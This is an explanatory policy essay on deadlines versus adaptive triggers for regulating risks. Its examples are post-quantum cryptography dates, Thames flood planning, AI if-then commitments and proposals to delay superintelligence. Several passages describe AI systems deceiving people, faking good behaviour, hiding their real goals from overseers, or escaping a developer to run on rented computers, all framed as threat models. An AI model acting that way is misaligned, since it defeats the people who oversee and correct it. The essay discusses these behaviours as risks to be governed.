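NIST's final report differs from its draft mainly in the first stage. According to a summary by NAESB, an American standards body for the energy industry, the draft would have deprecated RSA signatures in 2030 only at the weaker of its security levels. Moody (2024) announced the draft on an online forum in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. A reader, Mike Gardiner, replied that it seemed odd to treat methods as acceptable until a few months before banning them, and wondered why NIST didn't deprecate them all in 2030 or 2033. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the final version deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 at every approved key size.

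The five years between the 2030 and 2035 dates give older and less critical systems more time, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). NIST estimates that adopting the new methods across deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years. Counting from August 2024, adoption would finish between 2034 and 2044, so meeting even the 2035 date requires migration to go nearly as fast as NIST thinks possible. The 2030 date is realistic only because it applies to a small share of systems. A planner can work out the latest acceptable start from the lead time, but the government still had to decide how much to spend on moving faster.

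The order gives no reason for allowing signatures an extra year, but Mosca's inequality suggests one. An attacker gains nothing from storing most signatures, because forging one is useful only while people still trust the old method. So x is close to zero for signatures, and the test is whether y exceeds z. With the health service's figures, y is 8 and z is 15, which leaves seven years to spare.

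### How the dates have worked so far

The executive order only weakly binds future governments. It depends on funding from Congress, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and a later president can revoke it. It also shows how easily dates can change, since for the most sensitive systems it replaced a date set only four years before. The new date was earlier, so companies that had delayed in the hope of a postponement were not rewarded for waiting, unlike in the numerical example. But the change did penalise agencies that had sensibly spread their spending over the years to 2035.

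The order may influence firms more through what the government buys. It directs officials to propose a rule requiring contractors to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Companies that want federal business after that have a reason to invest now. Buyers also have a reason to invest now. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a National Security Agency warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

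It is harder to show that official dates have caused investment. Google announced its own 2029 deadline in spring 2026, before Trump signed the order, and Valsorda cites it as one of several expert warnings that the threat may be closer than people assume. Progress is also uneven. Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, explains that the research organisation MITRE, in a report on suppliers, found new key-establishment products on the market while signatures lagged. That fits the priority given to stored data, but suppliers still have much to do before 2031.

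There is better evidence that dates help people coordinate. Two computers can use a new encryption method only if both support it, so a bank gains little by upgrading alone. Its suppliers and its customers' browsers also have to support the method, and the bodies that write internet standards have to include it. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) lists milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems in Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain. Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft have each chosen 2029 for full migration. These dates fall within about two years of one another, although no treaty required them to match.

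For suppliers that sell in several countries, a common date matters more than a perfect one. They can build one product for the earliest deadline instead of guessing when each customer will be ready. But there are still many dates to track. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, counts 162 milestones for the move to post-quantum cryptography across 24 jurisdictions and finds regulators repeatedly setting earlier dates. A small firm may struggle to tell which milestones matter to it.

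A target date makes failure visible only if somebody checks progress before it arrives. GAO auditors examined 24 federal agencies and found that none had fully carried out three preparatory practices. Many agencies lacked expertise in cryptography, a procedure for listing their vulnerable systems, or plans for testing replacements. The auditors made 89 recommendations to 23 of the agencies.

The 2035 target alone could not have exposed these failures, because in 2025 it was still ten years away. The auditors measured agencies against interim tasks set by the White House budget office. They sent their findings to officials in September 2025 but did not publish them until October 2026, so the public could not see the failures for a year. The findings predate Trump's order, so they do not show how agencies have responded to it. The order adds early checks, including a named official in charge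 at each agency, written migration plans, and a pilot project to be finished by the end of 2027.

### Dates without a known remedy

The encryption case shows that a planner can use a known lead time to justify a target date even without knowing when the threat will arrive. This depends on knowing what people must do. Since August 2024, agencies have been able to choose a published standard, list the systems that need it, and estimate the time and cost of replacing them.

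A strict deadline a few years earlier might have pushed agencies into the wrong replacement. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a method NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. An agency that had rushed to adopt it would have become less secure. The government's 2035 target, set the same year, carried less of this risk than a near deadline because it left more than a decade to finish choosing the methods and install them, and NIST had other candidates built on different mathematics.

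Rushing has drawbacks even when the remedy is known. Valsorda had been drafting an article that advised engineers to deploy new key establishment at once but take their time over signatures. The new signatures are much larger, and he wanted to redesign internet protocols to suit them. He concluded that finishing in 2029 instead of 2035 would mean forcing them into the existing designs.

If nobody knows the remedy, nobody can estimate y, and Mosca's inequality cannot be applied. AI policy includes problems of both kinds. A company can estimate how long it would take to store its models on better-protected computers, so a legislature could reasonably set a date for that. No company can estimate how long it would take to prove that an AI system far more capable than people will remain under human control. If a law required such proof by 2030, engineers would not know what to build and inspectors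 would not know what to accept. In 2030, the government would have to ban the systems, postpone the rule, or accept some weaker test as proof.

The Illinois audit duty has elements of both. Developers know how to hire an auditor and publish a report, and the 2028 date gives auditing firms a reason to recruit and train staff. But auditors do not yet have settled tests for whether a frontier model is safe. The date can ensure that audits take place, but their value will depend on research that legislatures cannot schedule as confidently.

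## The case for governance that adapts to evidence

A legislature that cannot yet define a safe AI system can still decide in advance how it will respond as it learns more. Supporters of adaptive governance think this is often wiser than guessing at a target date. They draw on an economic argument about the value of waiting for information, and on a method flood planners use to avoid waiting too long. Adaptive plans can still cover long periods, as the flood plan for the Thames does.

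### What it is worth to wait

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced option value to environmental economics through the choice between developing a piece of land and preserving it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument in two periods. A government can permanently develop the land now, or leave it alone and choose again in the second period, when it will know what the preserved land is worth.

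Suppose a dam would earn 20 in the first period and 100 in the second. The untouched valley earns nothing in the first period and turns out to be worth either 20 or 160 in the second, with an even chance of each. A government that builds now earns 120 in total.

If the government waits but learns nothing, it can only compare the averages, 100 for the dam and 90 for the valley. It will build the dam in the second period and get 100, so it would have done better to build at once. But if it learns what the valley is worth, it will keep the valley if it is worth 160 and build the dam otherwise. That gives it 130 on average, so waiting is the better choice.

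The option value here is 30, the difference between waiting with the information and waiting without it:

option value = average value of choosing after learning − value of the choice that looks best on average

Option value is never negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns. It also does not depend on risk aversion, since the government in the example cares only about average outcomes.

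The OECD says this kind of option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more. If the government could remove the dam at no cost, it should build at once and take the dam down if the valley proved valuable. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the government decides. This is only partly true of AI. Some facts about a model emerge only when many people use it or somebody pays for tests, so a government that merely waits may learn little.

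In Arrow and Fisher's example, the irreversible step was development, so option value strengthened the case for leaving the land alone. The same reasoning can support postponing a rule, because companies cannot recover what they spend on complying. With AI, imposing a rule and releasing the technology can both be hard to undo. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. Option value may therefore favour delaying the technology rather than the rule.

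### How reliable a trigger has to be

Suppose a new technology has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will do 200 units of harm unless a rule is in force, and the rule costs society 40 units. The government can introduce the rule now, never introduce it, or wait for a trigger, such as a safety test result, before introducing it.

| | Cost if dangerous (30%) | Cost if harmless (70%) | Expected cost |
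|---|---|---|---|
| Rule now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No rule ever | 200 | 0 | 60 |
| Wait, and the trigger works | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| Wait, and the trigger fails | 200 | 0 | 60 |

If the technology is dangerous, the trigger fires in time with probability q. The expected cost of waiting is then:

12q + 60(1 − q) = 60 − 48q

Waiting costs less than acting now if q is above 20/48, or about 0.42. So waiting can be worthwhile even with a trigger that fails more often than it works, because there is a 70 per cent chance that the rule would be a waste of money.

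This calculation favors waiting partly because it assumes that the tests are free, that the trigger never fires for a harmless technology, that no harm happens before it fires, and that a late rule works as well as an early one and costs no more. Collingridge's account of entrenchment gives good reason to doubt the last assumption. If companies have built their products around the unregulated technology, a late rule might cost 100. The expected cost of waiting would then be 60 − 30q, and the trigger would have to work at least two times in three for waiting to be justified. If a late rule costs more than about 133, even a perfect trigger does not justify waiting.

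The answer also depends on the chance of danger. With the original costs, someone who puts it at 50 per cent needs a trigger that works at least three times in four. At 20 per cent, any trigger that sometimes works is better than acting now. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about whether a given trigger is good enough, though they may still agree on how to make it more reliable.

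### Pathways for the Thames

Flood planners have worked out in detail how to wait for evidence and still act in time. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined two earlier planning methods and used the result to draw up a plan for the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, used similar ideas in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan.

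Planners first agree on what the plan must achieve and on the range of futures it must cope with. Planners for the Thames wanted to manage tidal flooding until 2100 at a reasonable cost. Their central scenario was a 90-centimetre rise in extreme water levels by then. Their worst case was a rise of 4.2 metres, which they cut to 2.7 metres after further research.

The next step is to find the point at which each existing defence stops being enough. Engineers can calculate what water level would be too high for a wall to hold back without knowing when the sea will reach that level. They need climate forecasts only afterwards, to estimate the date.

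They then list possible ways to strengthen or replace each defence, and work out when those would fail in turn. One sequence for the Thames keeps the existing barrier for as long as possible:

| Rise in sea level | Action |
|---|---|
| 20–30 cm | Raise the smaller defences around the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Turn the barrier's gates further, so that they hold back higher water, and restore older high walls upstream |
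| 80–90 cm | Improve the barrier itself and raise the defences downstream |
| About 2.3 m | This sequence is no longer enough |

The planners draw all the workable sequences of actions on a pathways map, laid out like a metro map. Each line is an action, and the stations mark where planners can change to another. The most extreme line for the Thames ended in a barrage, a permanently closed dam across the river with locks for ships. But the lines did not separate until the sea had risen by more than 50 centimetres, and planners could still switch cheaply after that. They could therefore agree on the first steps without agreeing on the sea level in 2100. The large cut in the worst case did not change the early investments.

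After drawing the map, planners choose signposts and triggers. According to *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), the trigger for the first round of raising the downstream defences is based on water levels at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary. The agency acts when the level with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any year exceeds 5.24 metres above the national reference level, even if no tide has reached that height. It then raises the defences by 30 or 60 centimetres, depending on the location.

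Choosing a good signpost is difficult. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018) distinguish signposts for outside conditions, such as sea level, from signposts for how well the plan is working, such as flood damage. Flood damage may persuade officials more, but it has many causes, and severe floods are too rare to show a trend. Sea level often gives an earlier and clearer signal.

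Lead times set the latest date for each decision. In *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the Environment Agency expects the existing barrier to stop giving enough protection around 2070. Design and construction take so long that the agency must choose what to do by 2040.

The last step is to keep reassessing the plan. The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) reports that the first check found the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected.

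The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the first full revision of the plan. The agency brought forward the deadline for upgrading the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the decision on the barrier from 2050 to 2040, to allow enough time for planning and approval. The chosen option must still be working by 2070, so the agency in effect raised its estimate of the lead time from twenty years to thirty, a change that monitoring sea level alone would not have revealed.

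An adaptive plan can contain many dates. Landowners along the Thames have deadlines by which their flood defences must reach fixed heights, but the Environment Agency may bring those deadlines forward if climate projections change. When Parliament adopted net zero, it instead kept the date and changed the target.

London was an easy case in some ways. The existing barrier still offered decades of good protection, one variable drove most of the change in risk, and the sea rises slowly. AI capabilities can grow exponentially, which changes the calculation of when to start. Instead of subtracting the expected rise during the lead time, a planner has to divide by the expected growth:

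trigger level = failure level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a dangerous ability doubles by some measure every six months, and the safeguard against it takes two years to build. The ability will double four times over those two years, so people must start building the safeguard by the time the ability reaches one sixteenth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every four months, they must start by one sixty-fourth. At that stage, the evidence may not alarm many people.

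### How if-then commitments carry the idea to AI

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The news site Transformer also credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the UK government. Companies first published such policies in late 2023. In 2024, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others recommended these commitments in the journal *Science*, according to *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*.

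In Karnofsky's (2024) general form, capability X requires protections Y. In the Thames plan, X is the water level and Y is the higher wall. The commitment specifies who must act and what they must do, but nobody has to predict when they will need to do it.

A developer has to describe the threat scenario in detail to make a commitment precise enough to test. For a model that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, the primer's example is a malicious user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model triggers the commitment if it would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent.

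Nobody can run that experiment, because it would mean making and releasing a weapon. The primer suggests several substitutes. Volunteers could attempt the hardest steps in a laboratory with a harmless organism, some with the model's help and some without. Human experts could stand in for a future AI adviser over a chat service, which would show where advice helps most. Testers could then use the transcripts to write quicker, automated tests.

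The cheapest substitute, and the most common when the primer appeared, is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering these is easier than advising on a weapon, so a model that does badly is unlikely to be dangerous in this way. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because it may have memorised similar questions or be unable to guide a real project. Question-and-answer tests therefore become less useful as models improve, and developers have to pay for slower experiments.

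A developer must also specify in advance what action it will take, and companies differed on this in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic tied capability levels to particular safeguards. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels but planned to choose safeguards case by case. It had a signpost and a trigger but no settled action, so it would still face the hardest decision after the trigger was met.

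Companies still need forecasts to prepare. A company that expects its models to reach the trigger in three years can work out how many security engineers to hire now. Anthropic reported that its security and other safety teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

The primer acknowledges that if-then commitments work better for sudden, preventable disasters than for harms that build up through many small incidents. Competition is also a problem, so the primer suggests that early commitments include an escape clause that releases a company if a rival without such a commitment is close to overtaking it. The clause may help careful companies stay competitive, but it weakens the commitment when it matters most. The primer concludes that voluntary commitments will not be enough, and that governments will need to regulate and probably to coordinate with one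 another.

### What a government would need to have ready

A company's commitment covers only what the company will do. If a model escaped from its developer and began running on rented computers, officials would need to know which agency was in charge and whether it could order the computers' owners to shut them down. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for governments to prepare for such cases. In this method, a capability is something a government can do, rather than something an AI system can do.

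Mengesha and colleagues contrast two styles of planning. Under "predict-then-act", officials rank threats by likelihood and harm, then prepare for the highest-ranked ones. Under "monitor-and-adapt", they prepare responses that would help in many different futures and revisit the plan when the indicators they monitor change. Mengesha and colleagues think governments rely too heavily on prediction for AI, and use Britain as an example.

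According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. The two-year limit is too short because it would exclude a danger four years away even if the protection against it took four years to build.

In Mengesha and colleagues' other British example, an influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but officials did not prepare for a disease that, like Covid-19, spreads through people without symptoms. This is weaker evidence against prediction than they suggest, because a pandemic did come, but it is good evidence against preparing for only one kind of pandemic.

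Their method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they pick three features, each with two possible values, and look for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations. The features for cyberattacks are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the dangerous capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval.

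Choosing scenarios for variety rather than likelihood is meant to avoid the bias that comes from picking them by hand. For example, of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used to decide what capabilities the country needed, 12 involved terrorism.

Raters then consider every capability in every scenario. They answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
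- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also score each capability's effectiveness and side effects from one to three. A government can then apply any rule to the ratings. Under a "no-regret" rule, for example, it would favour capabilities that are at least partly effective in many scenarios without causing severe damage.

In the pilot, all but one of the capabilities the team rated needed preparation before a crisis. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. They matter less if a government counts only actions that could change the course of a crisis. By that standard, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off a model's deployment qualified in 32 per cent. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable,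 so a government with most of them might still fail.

These results illustrate the method and are not reliable enough to guide a budget. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did not use a large panel of experts but rated them themselves. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios would mean judging 1,820 combinations, each of which would need answers to several questions, preferably from several people.

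The method leaves out probabilities, but it still isn't neutral, because a type of crisis with more scenarios in the library counts for more. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe. The library also fits a future of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress. The method sets no triggers, so it can help a government decide what to have ready but not when to pay for it.

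### Whether adaptation is delay by another name

Critics suspect that promising to adapt is a respectable way of doing nothing. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a commitment someone might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if a system appeared to deceive people or fake good behaviour. The essay argues that models have since met or nearly met such conditions, so companies should pause now.

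The argument relies on hindsight, since companies did not make that promise in 2020 and might have insisted on a higher threshold. But it identifies a real danger, which is that people who keep rewriting their triggers can always choose ones no model has reached yet.

The better reply to the critics is that adaptive planning involves acting now as well as waiting. An adaptive plan, as Haasnoot and colleagues describe it, combines long-term options with immediate actions. These early actions are usually "low-regret", meaning worthwhile in most plausible futures, and they keep later choices open. In London, the low-regret action was to maintain and raise the existing defences, which reduced the risk of flooding and gave planners more time before choosing a new barrier.

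Keeping options open takes work as well. The Environment Agency has seven options for the Thames after 2070, and it needs rights to land for all of them until it chooses one. Demand for land along the estuary is very high, so if the agency simply waited until 2040, the best site for a barrier might already have houses on it.

The earlier example of the rule costing 40 shows how much such preparation can save. If the trigger works 40 per cent of the time, waiting has an expected cost of 40.8, slightly more than acting at once. Suppose the government spends 5 now on better tests, trained inspectors and a draft of the rule, and this makes the trigger work 80 per cent of the time. The expected cost of waiting falls to 21.6, or 26.6 including the preparation, so preparing early makes it cheaper to hold back the rule than to impose it at once.

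Some low-regret measures are also available for AI. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that strong security for model weights would help against many threats, perhaps including some nobody has thought of yet. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check their working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators, neither of which should cost much. Critics are right to be suspicious of a government that does none of this and has not decided who will act when a trigger is met.

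The reply is less convincing when the only effective protection requires a large sacrifice. Better security and clearer lines of command will not help much if the danger is a system that nobody knows how to control. If the only sure protection is not to build it, a government has to choose between giving up the system's benefits before the danger is certain and relying on a trigger that may come too late.

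## Proposals to delay superintelligence to a set date or until conditions are met

Governments could delay building a superintelligent system until somebody knows how to control it. Such a delay sets a date or condition for the technology itself, whereas the Illinois audit act sets a date for a rule. Campaigners have proposed delays ranging from six months to an indefinite period. Two works from 2026 address how long a delay should be. One is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040, and the other is a mathematical paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who usually favours a much shorter wait.

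### Pauses by date and by condition

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers were to use the time to agree on shared safety rules. The letter gave no estimate of how long that work would take, and developers did not pause.

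*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, proposes that governments first pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would use that time to make the ban stable internationally and to develop a science of controlling AI. The 20 years are therefore a kind of lead time, but nobody can say how long this work will take because nobody has done it before.

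The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It sets no date for lifting the ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, propose a treaty that would also have no end date.

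A pause with an end date expires on schedule, like a sunset clause, even if developers have learned nothing. A conditional ban stays in place until somebody shows that the conditions have been met, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to build. But the 2025 statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, and a determined minority could dispute the consensus for decades. One risk of a pause listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is that people accept a brief moratorium, which then becomes a permanent ban.

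### The timetable of *AI 2040: Plan A*

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction" in its announcement. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* assumes that America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they would in real life.

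| Step | Year in the scenario | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China make a deal and halt the training of new models | 2029 | A US president who wants a deal, and China's consent |
| Training resumes under a shared ceiling on capabilities | Early 2030s | Agreed rules and a way to verify them |
| Both countries raise the ceiling together | Early to mid-2030s | The consent of both governments |
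| Development halts near the level of top human experts | Mid-2030s | AI reaching that level |
| AI gains a veto over a few powers, such as launching nuclear weapons | About 2040 | Near-certainty that the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably has the goals people intended |
| Superintelligence | 2040 | A method of alignment that also works for superintelligence |

The right-hand column matters more than the middle one because almost every step waits for a condition, and the years are the plan's estimates of when people would meet it. If nobody has solved alignment by 2040, for example, the halt can continue indefinitely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, discussed the plan in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

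The last date is especially loose. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains that superintelligence follows soon after the handover of powers only to keep the story moving. If the trusted AI systems of 2040 thought they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them until then. So 2040 is not a target date, although it is in the scenario's title and many readers will take it for one.

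Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, advised removing the dates for this reason. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the responses. He thinks a scenario has to follow one timeline, and that critics would have mocked an undated plan. Both have a point, but readers who remember only "superintelligence in 2040" will miss the condition that makes the plan cautious.

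The plan is also vague about who decides when a condition has been met. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Such AI would be valuable but would undermine safety checks done before release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, and American regulators want it banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

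The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with a procedure. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even case-by-case bargaining would be better than the present situation. He may be right, but the objection applies to every step in the table that needs both governments' consent. Without a procedure, either government could keep the ceiling where it is by refusing to agree, or try to use threats to raise it.

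The writers put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

### How long is too short, and how long is too long

Kokotajlo expects alignment to take more than a year. Researchers cannot rely on fixing faults as they appear, because an AI system that understood its situation might hide its real goals until nobody could stop it. Methods may also change several times between today's models and superintelligence, and each change could force developers to stop and start again. He doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could finish in a few years.

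The plan would halt AI development near the human level instead of now because it needs AI systems good enough to help with alignment but not so capable that people lose control of them. If such systems can't be trusted, or if they help less than Kokotajlo hopes, his estimate implies that ten years is too short.

Alexander gives four reasons for not waiting much longer than a decade or two:

- **Agreements collapse.** The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about thirty years, but the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.
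- **Hidden computing power catches up.** The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. A government that secretly kept the other 1.5 per cent would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.
- **Dangerous training gets cheaper.** Chips and algorithms improve each year. Within a few decades, a university's computers might be able to train a system that today would need a data centre the size of a city, and inspectors could not find them all.
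- **Other risks accumulate.** Nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible while people wait, and a safe superintelligence might prevent them.

All four set an upper limit on the delay, so the delay can last no longer than the lowest of them. There is little evidence for the first limit. The two nuclear agreements lasted very different lengths of time, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. But even a modest yearly chance of collapse adds up. An agreement with a 5 per cent chance of failing each year has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty.

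The hidden-chips limit rests on a calculation about a secret project that nobody has observed. If inspectors missed 5 per cent of the chips instead of 1.5 per cent, the safe period would be shorter. The limit from cheaper training could also arrive early, since one good idea might suddenly cut the cost of training. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement argued that governments should restrict publication of AI research to slow such discoveries. Kokotajlo was open to this but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

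### The case for 25 years or more

*AI 2040 Plan A* treats Plan S, which shuts down frontier development altogether, as a serious alternative. According to passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Plan S is better if an agreement would be stable and if building more capable AI early on would add more danger than help. Plan A is better if the agreement is fragile and more capable AI would be both safe and useful. The scenario leans towards Plan A on the grounds that a shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade and set off another race.

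Some of the people who worked on the scenario would wait longer. A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce it, would prefer either a shutdown of more than 25 years or a version of Plan A with tight limits on the supply of computing power. He thinks that in many possible futures the limits alone would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Plan A itself lets countries build many more data centres while holding back new algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed, the extra chips would make the new race faster, so the plan requires both sides to be ready to destroy them.

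Another commenter wanted to use the extra decades to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. Kokotajlo answered that raising the whole population's intelligence by the proposed amount was almost impossible within 30 years, and very unlikely even within 60. A long pause can be worth having without such a programme, but a pause meant to wait for its results would have to last as long as the programme takes, and 25 years would not be enough.

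Soares thinks Plan A would fail as written because people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He still calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and he hopes that trying it would produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown. He sees the plan's halt near human-level AI as useful mainly because it offers a chance to turn back.

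### The case against waiting

Other critics think that delay would have large downsides and few benefits. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asks what researchers could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made Mythos, a later Anthropic model, safer. He thinks safety has improved alongside capability because customers want products that follow instructions. He would not accept large restrictions on property rights without a much clearer account of the danger and the remedy.

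His question about 2023 is a good argument against pausing before researchers have the systems they need to study. It is weaker against Plan A, which lets AI advance to the level of top human experts before the long halt. Customer demand also doesn't help much with a fault that an AI system hides from its customers.

Many opponents also doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks this doubt explains most of the disagreement and is unsure who is right. He suggests that the two sides agree now on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and become much more open to a pause if enough of them are met within a set period. People who expect no emergency could accept this because they think it would never apply. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since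 people have crossed many supposed red lines in AI with little hesitation.

### Bostrom's model of optimal timing

Bostrom makes a different argument for limiting delay, which applies even if superintelligence is near and dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease that superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. The operation may kill the patient at once, but refusing it is also dangerous.

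His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, he assumes that everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

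(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would drop to 33 per cent. The first limit is therefore high mostly because of the assumption about ageing.

The next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of delay exposes people to the ordinary chance of dying before the launch, m₀, which is 1/40. After a successful launch the yearly chance is m₁, or 1/1,400. If the AI risk shrinks at a steady yearly rate k, the model's best moment to launch is when that risk has fallen to:

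(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk reaches 19 per cent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for a range of cases:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
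| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the initial risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly. If safety improves quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it improves very slowly, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

The recommended delay can change sharply with people's values, even when the physical risks stay the same. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and safety work reduces it by 1 per cent a year, the basic model recommends launching at once. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the model again recommends launching at once. If extra years are worth less to people the longer they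 live, the best delay becomes 4.4 years.

Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. He assumes that researchers will learn fastest when they first have the actual system to study, and more slowly later. In one example, they reduce risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year, and 5 per cent or less after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years for an initial risk of 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80 per cent. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then be prepared to slow its deployment.

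Plan A is similar, with a fairly quick approach to very capable AI followed by a halt. The two sides disagree about how long the halt should last, and much of that disagreement comes from how soon each expects safety research to run out of easy gains.

Bostrom's last model is the most relevant to the choice between dates and conditions. The decision-maker does not know how risky the system is, and considers seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, equally likely. As safety work proceeds, researchers run tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best plan is to let the results determine when to launch. In one case, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. In both cases, this plan does better overall than a fixed delay, provided that leaders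 act on the results.

The models count only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges that including future generations could justify far longer delays, as he argued in 2003. Among people alive today, an 80-year-old has more to gain from an early launch than a child who can expect to live another 70 years. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but a company in a race could easily quote the 97 per cent figure without the assumptions behind it.

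### An illustration of the best delay

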